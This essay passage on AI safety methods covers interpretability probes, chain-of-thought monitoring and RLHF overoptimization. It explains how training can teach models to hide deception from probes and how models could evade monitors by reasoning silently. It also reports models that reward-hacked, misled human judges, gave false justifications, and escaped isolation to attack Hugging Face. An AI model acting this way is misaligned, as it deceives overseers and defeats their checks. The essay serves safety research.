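Christiano, who gave those odds, thinks the work is essential and argues that incomprehensibility is at the root of the alignment problem. He can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems of a certain kind, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works. So nobody can tell what change in its inputs would make it fail, or see from its activations that it is failing. Anthropic's researchers similarly want to know whether a model reaches a good answer "for the right reason", since a model can behave well in a test for many different reasons.

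This is a strong argument that behaviour alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that reading the internals will be enough, or that anyone will learn to do it in time. Christiano gives only a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC's approach as a backup plan. A developer could reasonably conclude that existing methods deserve most of the effort.

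Sceptics can point to the results of Karvonen and colleagues, and to the tiny models in *AlgZoo* that nobody fully understands. They can also argue more generally that an interpretability tool that covers part of a network can show that deception is present but not that it is absent, because the deception may be in the part it doesn't cover. A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know that deception is absent. Researchers can measure how often a tool misses flaws by planting them in a model and having auditors search for them, and Anthropic has published an open-source model for this purpose. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

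The disagreement is partly about whether to aim for a complete understanding of a network or, more pragmatically, for partial understanding that helps with a particular task. On present evidence, the pragmatic aim is easier to defend. A probe that finds sabotage gives developers a reason to investigate, and it takes little effort to run. If it finds nothing, they learn much less, and they shouldn't drop another safeguard because of that result.

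### Training against the signal

Even with a reliable detector, developers must decide what to do when it goes off. Training the model until the alarm stops is the obvious response, but it can ruin the detector. Suppose a model gains 5 points of reward by deceiving its overseer, a probe gives visible deception a score of 1, and developers subtract 10 times the probe's score. Visible deception then loses the model 5 points overall, while deception that the probe scores at 0 still gains 5, so training can teach the model to hide its deception from the probe.

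| What the model does | Reward from deception | Penalty from the probe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceives, and the probe detects it | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Deceives, and the probe misses it | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The probe reads activations in one direction, given by its weights *w*. Training can lower the score by removing the deception, or by moving the same information to activations that *w* ignores and having later layers read it from there. The second change keeps the 5 points. Gradient descent will follow whichever change raises the total, even if the model has no information about the probe. Developers can fit a new probe afterwards, but they need fresh examples of deception, which the old probe can no longer find.

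Using a probe to choose between models can make it less reliable, even if the developer never trains on it. If every version of a model is deceptive and the probe misses 5% of them independently, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until a version passes will probably release a deceptive one. The safest use of a probe is therefore to flag deception in deployment, so that developers can look for its cause in the training process instead of changing the model until the probe stops flagging it.

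ARC can't follow this advice, because it plans to train the model against the estimate of how often the model will fail. It needs an estimator that stays accurate during this training. ARC's researcher doubts that anyone could build one by studying a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would, and a network's weights could in principle be scrambled in the same way. ARC therefore wants to follow the whole of training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before it can be hidden.

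## Monitoring the chain of thought

Developers would need much less of this work on internals if models did their important reasoning in text, because an overseer could read it. Reasoning models already write a chain of thought before they answer or act. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually another language model, reads that text and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one, or ask a person to review it.

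Anyone who relies on such a monitor gives up the third requirement, that the scheme work without humans understanding the model. They are betting that models will keep reasoning in text people can read, and the monitor is of little use if models stop. So far the bet has served developers well. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, in an interview for *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026).

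OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the recorded attack through the new system, which alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. But the system also uses activation probes and reviews the agents' actions, so the replay doesn't show how much monitoring the chain of thought contributed.

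### What the bet depends on

The fullest case for relying on chain-of-thought monitoring is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It argues that models' reasoning is likely to be readable because they need to write it out to solve hard problems, and tend to do so even when they don't need to. Monitoring also requires that the text reflect the computation that matters, and that training preserve all these conditions.

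Models need to write because of the design of the Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers, then outputs a token, which is a word or part of a word. Information can get from the top of the stack back to the bottom only through the text. If each layer counts as one step, a model with *L* layers can take at most *L* steps in sequence before it writes something. If it writes *n* tokens of reasoning before its answer, it can take up to (*n* + 1)*L*. A model with 100 layers must therefore write at least 49 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that needs 5,000 steps in sequence, however capable it is.

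This shows only that some of the information has to pass through the text. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect models not to do this by default, because pretraining on human writing strongly biases them towards using words as people do.

Models' tendency to write out their reasoning is easier to observe. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward or obeying an instruction planted on a website. Chains of thought also show when a test isn't measuring ordinary behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in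 real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Monitoring is much more dependable when a model needs to write out its reasoning than when it only tends to. A model that needs to can't stop just because circumstances change, but a small change in training could remove a tendency. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of the monitors' success so far depended on each. They also leave open whether the worst harms require much reasoning. An AI system probably has to plan to copy itself to another computer unnoticed. But if a company lets an agent move money or delete records, the agent could do severe harm through a single bad decision that took no visible reasoning.

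### Whether the text reflects the reasoning

In April 2025, Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked whether two models mentioned a hint when it changed their answer. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

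These percentages may understate how informative the text is. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. The false justifications would still mislead a monitor, whichever measure is used.

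The kind of task matters more. A model can often answer a test question without writing anything, so its chain of thought may be made up to justify an answer it already has. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Scott Emmons distinguished this from cases in which the model can't reach the answer without writing. According to Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, they concluded that models of the time could not be trusted to report their reasoning accurately when writing was optional, but did report their steps faithfully when it was necessary. For example, if a model does long multiplication by writing down intermediate results, the later steps use those results, so false ones would make the answer wrong.

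Schulz uses the distinction to build a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model can't carry out a dangerous task without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would detect it if the model used its chain of thought for that task. The chain of thought can include irrelevant material and omit other reasoning, as long as the dangerous reasoning has to appear in it.

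The first step is harder to test than it sounds. A model that can't write a chain of thought may reason in its visible answer instead, which makes it look more capable without written reasoning than it is. Some models do better when they can output meaningless filler tokens, which give them extra room to compute, so a developer who forbids these may underestimate what the model can do silently. The model might also underperform on purpose.

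### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure two parts of it. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same answer. They had a language model score both, and checked that the scores changed when they deliberately damaged the text. They then applied the method to several leading models on difficult benchmarks, and all scored well. They warn that the method measures only default behaviour and can't replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

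OpenAI built a larger set of tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- Researchers change something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer.
- Researchers choose a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and ask the monitor which one the model used.
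- Researchers measure some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and ask the monitor to predict it.

*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of the cases in which a model cheated and clears 80% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case catches all the cheating but scores 0 because it clears none of the others.

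OpenAI found most leading models fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers, and longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. Asking the model afterwards whether it had, for example, done anything "sketchy" also helped. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought that the question produced, since the models revealed less in their replies. Monitoring worked badly on one set of tasks, where models changed their judgements to please a user and their chains of thought rarely showed it.

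A more recent result goes against the general pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI released in November 2026, review records of simulated security tasks in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. According to Exame, the reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reviewer may have accepted plausible explanations for bad actions, or two models from the same family may share blind spots, which AISI considers a risk. OpenAI didn't explain why the reviewer did worse or say how many records it saw, so this could be a quirk of one test, but it does show that adding the chain of thought can make a monitor worse.

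### What training does to the text

The chain of thought is informative partly because developers mostly don't train it directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning they reward the final result, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent unless they reward the reasoning too.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied the most direct case by penalising a model in training for bad thoughts. Schulz cites their work as showing that models can learn to obscure their reasoning in realistic circumstances. Training against a probe carries the same risk.

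Developers may also penalise the text without meaning to. In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, automated graders saw chains of thought that should have been hidden from them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis that this did little damage to monitorability. That is mildly reassuring about small amounts of pressure, but the incident suggests that developers can easily lose track of what their graders see.

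Korbak and colleagues describe subtler pressures. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too. A penalty on length encourages the model to skip steps. And since rewards for correct results don't favour readable English, enough training on them could make the reasoning drift away from it. Korbak and colleagues don't want developers to promise never to supervise the chain of thought, because some ways of doing so might improve alignment by more than they harm monitoring, though this is still an open question.

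At the end of 2025, the evidence on ordinary reinforcement learning was encouraging. OpenAI followed two of its largest training runs and found that average monitorability rose early on and then changed little. But on tasks where the models could manage with less reasoning, their chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

Researchers also tested whether a model could change its chain of thought on request, since a model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. OpenAI's test gives the model an ordinary problem and an instruction about how to reason, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at this, but the finding held for only six months.

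### Reasoning without text

The argument that models need to write out their reasoning depends on the number of steps they can take between one token and the next. Engineers can increase that number, for example by sending information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so that the model uses some layers more than once before it outputs a token. They call this recurrent depth, and they call a network that has it a looped Transformer. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that a model running 100 layers twice may reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, and that it needs less memory.

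In the earlier example, running all 100 layers twice would reduce the minimum number of written tokens from 49 to 24. If the model ran them 50 times, it could take all 5,000 steps without writing anything.

A more radical design lets the model continue from its own internal state instead of from text. This could make reasoning much more efficient, because an internal state can hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas an internal state might consist of 10,000 16-bit numbers, or 160,000 bits. A model would use only part of that capacity, but even a small part would be far more than 17 bits. Researchers call such internal reasoning "neuralese", since the model can continue from it but people can't read it.

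Kahn reports that in some studies, looped Transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. They also make it harder for competitors to train their own models by copying the chain of thought. These are strong commercial reasons to use them, but nobody has shown that a leading model can do all its hard reasoning this way.

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. He said the number of steps Astra takes before each token is within a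 factor of two of the number for GPT-4, released in 2023.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can't do close to 50 times as much silent reasoning as an ordinary model. Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about what it would make normal. Daniel Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI didn't go further, other companies might do so.

### The position in late 2026

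OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the model was released, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It includes tests by AISI.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem the model can solve half the time with no chain of thought (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
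| Obeys an instruction about how to reason, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys an instruction about how to reason, in a separate test (AISI) | 48% | 93% |

The lengths in the first row are the time a person would need. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. Even so, if a model can do mathematics that would take a person half an hour without writing anything down, that is a serious problem for an argument based on what models can't do without written reasoning. Sabotage can require several steps of planning, as competition mathematics can, though the two tasks are different.

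Most of the decline in monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often omitted the evidence a monitor would need, and were more often empty. In several tests, the gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length, but in others it remained. When researchers changed the prompt for some health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. On impossible coding tasks, Sol would openly describe bypassing a rule, while Astra often called the same trick ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

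Monitors that saw only the models' actions and final answers were more accurate on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But this didn't make up for the lost text, and a monitor that saw everything still did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths.

One part of the case for monitoring still holds: the chain of thought seems to be readable when a task requires it. Astra can sometimes get past OpenAI's monitors when told to, but OpenAI found no sign that it can hide the reasoning for a task that requires a long chain of thought. AISI also found Astra's compressed writing generally understandable, though it had more phrases whose meaning was unclear. However, the model can now do more without writing out its reasoning.

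OpenAI doesn't fully know why Astra's control over its chain of thought increased. It is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that the new architecture didn't cause the increase. Astra's control grew markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. Nine months earlier, the company had found that reinforcement learning had little effect on average monitorability. The two results are about different properties, but the earlier one is now weaker evidence of what to expect from later models.

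OpenAI responded by relying more on alignment. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. OpenAI considered Astra safe to release because it did better than Sol on most alignment tests. But researchers learn a lot about alignment by reading chains of thought, so good test results are weaker evidence when a model is less monitorable. In the system card, OpenAI commits to accepting no further loss of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit.

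Two later publications make the trend look worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes increased how much models can do without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase how well they control one. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, adds that in some of the tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding detection. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

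The effect of pretraining is the most troubling part, because developers can't avoid it by keeping the old architecture or hiding the chain of thought from graders. Every developer is trying to reduce the perplexity of its base models, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. This is a correlation, and these models differ in other ways too, but it fits OpenAI's own study.

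Developers might be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which is high when reading the chain of thought greatly reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do. The method uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models whose chains of thought the researchers had made less monitorable.

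Those models had been deliberately damaged for the experiment, and they may be easier to repair than a leading model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning. A chain of thought can also predict an action perfectly without giving the real reason for it. If a model writes that it will recommend a drug because it is the safest, and then does recommend it, the text predicted the output well, but it would have done so equally well if the model had actually chosen the drug to please the user.

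### The monitorability tax

If readable reasoning is going to disappear by default, developers who want to keep it will have to give up some capability or use extra computation to avoid that loss. This is called the monitorability tax, and it is a kind of alignment tax.

OpenAI introduced the term after training a series of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100. It found that a smaller model with more reasoning could be about as capable as a large model with little reasoning. The smaller model was also easier to monitor, because more of its thinking was in text, but it used more computation. Suppose the smaller model needs a tenth of the computation per token but writes 20 times as many tokens. It then uses twice as much computation, which is a tax of 100%. It may also take longer to answer, which OpenAI left out of the comparison.

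These numbers are only an illustration. OpenAI says that for the same extra computation, the smaller model would be only slightly less capable than the large one with more reasoning, but its summary gives no percentage. OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability only on mathematics, science and programming, so even "slightly" is uncertain.

The reported reductions in computation from looped Transformers give another estimate of the tax. If a looped model needs 50% less computation, a developer who refuses to use one needs twice as much, and the tax is 100%. If it needs 90% less, the tax is 900%. These estimates of what developers could give up in future are rough, because Kahn doesn't name the studies behind the figures and they may not apply to the largest models. A company that refused only the limited looping in Astra would presumably lose much less.

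A company would find it hard to bear a tax of 100% alone, for the reasons in the race argument. Kokotajlo therefore asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with proper technical specifications. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, later joined OpenAI and were pushing for industry-wide commitments of this kind. OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October. According to Understanding AI, they believe the dismissals were connected with their concerns about monitorability, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that raising safety concerns played no part. In an open letter, they asked leading companies not to do anything that further reduces monitorability while safety depends on it.

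### Scoring the bet

Chain-of-thought monitoring isn't scalable in Christiano's sense. A far better optimizer would write only what helped it get a high reward, and it would need to write less as it became able to do more between tokens. This could happen even if training never rewarded concealment, and AISI's measurements suggest that it has already begun. Monitoring could still work as a temporary scheme, which only has to last long enough to help produce the next safeguard.

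Monitoring the chain of thought cost little while the most capable models reasoned readably by default, because the developer had to pay only for the monitor. OpenAI now monitors all the work Astra does with tools, and says this takes significant computation. The cost should stay roughly in proportion to the amount of work, so it doesn't meet Christiano's criterion of a shrinking share of the total, though developers can probably afford it. The monitorability tax is harder to predict, but it will grow if silent reasoning becomes more efficient.

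Chain-of-thought monitoring stops working when nobody can follow the text. AI readers might understand reasoning that people can't, so monitoring could remain useful for longer. But people would then have to trust one AI system's account of what another was thinking. Schulz classes an argument that depends on this as deference to an AI system, which is the hardest kind of safety case to make.

The bet's supporters can say in advance what would prove them wrong. They could choose tasks that would be catastrophic for a model to carry out and that current models can do only with a long chain of thought. They would be wrong if a model succeeded at such a task with its chain of thought switched off, or with one from which a capable reader could learn nothing about what the model was doing. On AISI's maths test, silent ability grew by a factor of 8.6 from Sol to Astra. Another increase of that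 size would take it to about four and a half hours, and one more to about 38 hours. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, but developers can repeat the measurement for every new model.

Developers should not rely on the monitor's alarms to find out whether it still works. The number of alarms would fall if models stopped writing down their bad intentions, just as it would if the models became better behaved.

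## Reinforcement learning from human feedback against the three requirements

Developers use chain-of-thought monitoring on a model that they have already trained to behave well by some other method. Since InstructGPT, that method has usually been RLHF or a derivative of it. RLHF costs little, and developers can use it without understanding the model. But it needs judges who can tell good outputs from bad ones, and it becomes less reliable as the model gets better at finding outputs that the judges overrate.

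### The method

RLHF assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that a person choosing between two answers usually picks the one with the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes this exact. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

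People never report these scores, so the reward model has to infer them from the choices people make. For each comparison, its loss is

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen answer) − *r*(rejected answer)).

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the other and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, and gradient descent adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. In one test, their reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by the labellers whose rankings they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

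Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, π, to maximize

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward for the answers *y* that the model writes to prompts *x*. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model π₀. KL divergence measures this drift by averaging the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, over the answers the new model writes. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, raising one of them to 90% gives a divergence of 0.37, and raising it to 100% gives 0.69.

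The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from answers much like those the starting model writes, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. This objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores two points more than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 7.4 with β = 1 and about 485 million with β = 0.1. With a small β, the reward model's scores therefore almost entirely determine which answers the trained model gives.

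### Overoptimization

A reward model only estimates the quality of an answer, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how score and quality diverge. Measuring true quality would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on the labels. They then optimized language models against these other reward models and recorded how the gold score changed.

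One way to optimize is best-of-*n* sampling, with the reward model choosing the best answer. This moves the model's output away from its starting point by a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

true reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. Taking *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 as an illustration gives these values:

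| Answers sampled | KL divergence | *d* | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at about 147 samples, and the whole gain is gone by 24 million. The imitation's own score rises throughout the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it later predicted the results at 60,000.

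Nobody is likely to draw 24 million answers to a prompt, but reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* does. The curve for reinforcement learning has a slightly different form, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), but also rises and then falls.

Random errors in the reward model would not be enough to cause the fall in true reward. The answer with the highest score is likely to be one the reward model overrates, so part of any gain in score is error. If errors vary as much as true quality does, half of each extra point of score is real. With well-behaved errors, the true reward would therefore keep rising, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model favours length, and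 optimization pushes the language model towards answers far too long to be useful.

In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, and at any given distance from the starting model it made no measurable difference to true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty only limits how far training moves the model, and the developer still has to know where to set that limit.

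"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion, and that its true reward peaked at almost the same KL distance from the initial model. This is encouraging for scalability because it goes against the fear that a more capable model will exploit the same reward model sooner. But the experiments covered only two sizes. According to the paper, neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the curves may break down for models that are.

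Later researchers confirmed the basic pattern and tried to prevent it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Other researchers combined several reward models, or marked down answers whose scores were uncertain. These remedies help, but Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

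The question that matters most for scalability is how much human data a developer needs in order to keep optimizing safely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. If *K* is smaller than log *M*, the developer is leaving some improvement unused. If it is larger, the extra drift has no information behind it and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

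The logarithm arises because a developer with *M* comparisons can at most identify the best of the compared answers, and the best of *M* random draws from a bell curve beats the average by only about √(2 log *M*) standard deviations. Similarly, the tallest of a thousand people is not much taller than the tallest of a hundred.

If the gain follows this rule exactly, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Even a developer who needs a smaller increase would get almost nothing extra from using a better optimizer on the same comparisons, and adding comparisons increases the gain very slowly.

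Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted very well, though a plain logarithm did about equally well for the smallest reward model. They have not yet tested it with human judgements, or by training a language model instead of choosing among its answers. Their proof also assumes that the quality of one answer carries no information about the quality of another, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalizes. The experiments are stronger evidence here than the proof, because the rule still fitted on prompts the reward models had never seen.

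RLHF therefore fails Christiano's limit test, since a perfect optimizer would go past the peak. In practice, developers can stop near the peak, or collect fresh comparisons of the model's new answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total drift into *k* rounds should raise the final reward by an amount proportional to log *k*, if the curve doesn't change between rounds. This is a workable fix for today's models, but people have to keep applying it, and it doesn't correct their own errors.

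### Errors that the judges share

Overoptimization of this kind would disappear if the reward model predicted human choices perfectly. People would still sometimes choose the wrong answer, and they often make the same mistake.

Suppose people's hidden score for an answer is its quality, plus one point if it sounds confident. Collecting more comparisons averages out the reward model's random errors but not the extra point for confidence, which even a perfect reward model would reproduce. By the exact solution above, training then multiplies the probability of a confident answer, relative to a hesitant one of the same quality, by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Gao and colleagues could not observe this effect because they defined their judge's scores as the truth.

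Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people, using tasks where the right answer was already known. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. The judges weren't told which outputs were which. Readers had three minutes per output and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

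Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit to assess arguments on the same kind of question, and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. They had too little human data on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators fairly well, since the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

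| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely made the outputs more correct in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two options.

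Wen and colleagues found that between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the task, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators did not try less hard either, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. The damage therefore probably came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

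The trained models had become better at making wrong answers look right. They made up authoritative-looking statistics and argued consistently for a wrong answer, where the original model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's incorrect program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

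The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the judges worked under time limits. People with an afternoon for each output would surely have caught more. But commercial preference data often comes from people who spend about a minute on a comparison, so the limits were generous by that standard. The programming result is also weaker evidence about RLHF than the other two, because its reward came from tests rather than a learned model of human choices.

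A probe that detected deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly in another model also failed here, doing little better than chance on this model's programs.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examines another use of RLHF, repairing bad behaviour caused by a different stage of training. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code.

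RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made this model behave well in tests that resembled chats, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where the model uses tools on a longer job. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that RLHF had fixed the misalignment. A wider variety of RLHF prompts was more effective, so part of the problem is that the training covered too few situations, which developers can fix. But they have to anticipate the relevant situations, and someone has to be able to judge the model's behavior in them, which is harder for a long series of actions than for a chat reply.

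### What RLHF costs

RLHF does much better on competitiveness. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day). For the largest InstructGPT model, the imitation stage took another 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together added less than 2%. Leike's guess of 5–20% for the whole project is higher because it includes researchers' time, labelling and software.

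OpenAI got a much better product for that money. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models, at least for the kinds of requests their customers made.

The training made the model worse at reading comprehension (tested by SQuAD and DROP), at choosing sensible endings for short passages (HellaSwag), and at translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues first tried to fix this with a heavier KL penalty, which holds the model closer to GPT-3. This greatly reduced the reward, and the reading scores never fully recovered.

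Mixing in some pretraining worked better. They added a term to the objective,

γ × E[log π(*x*)],

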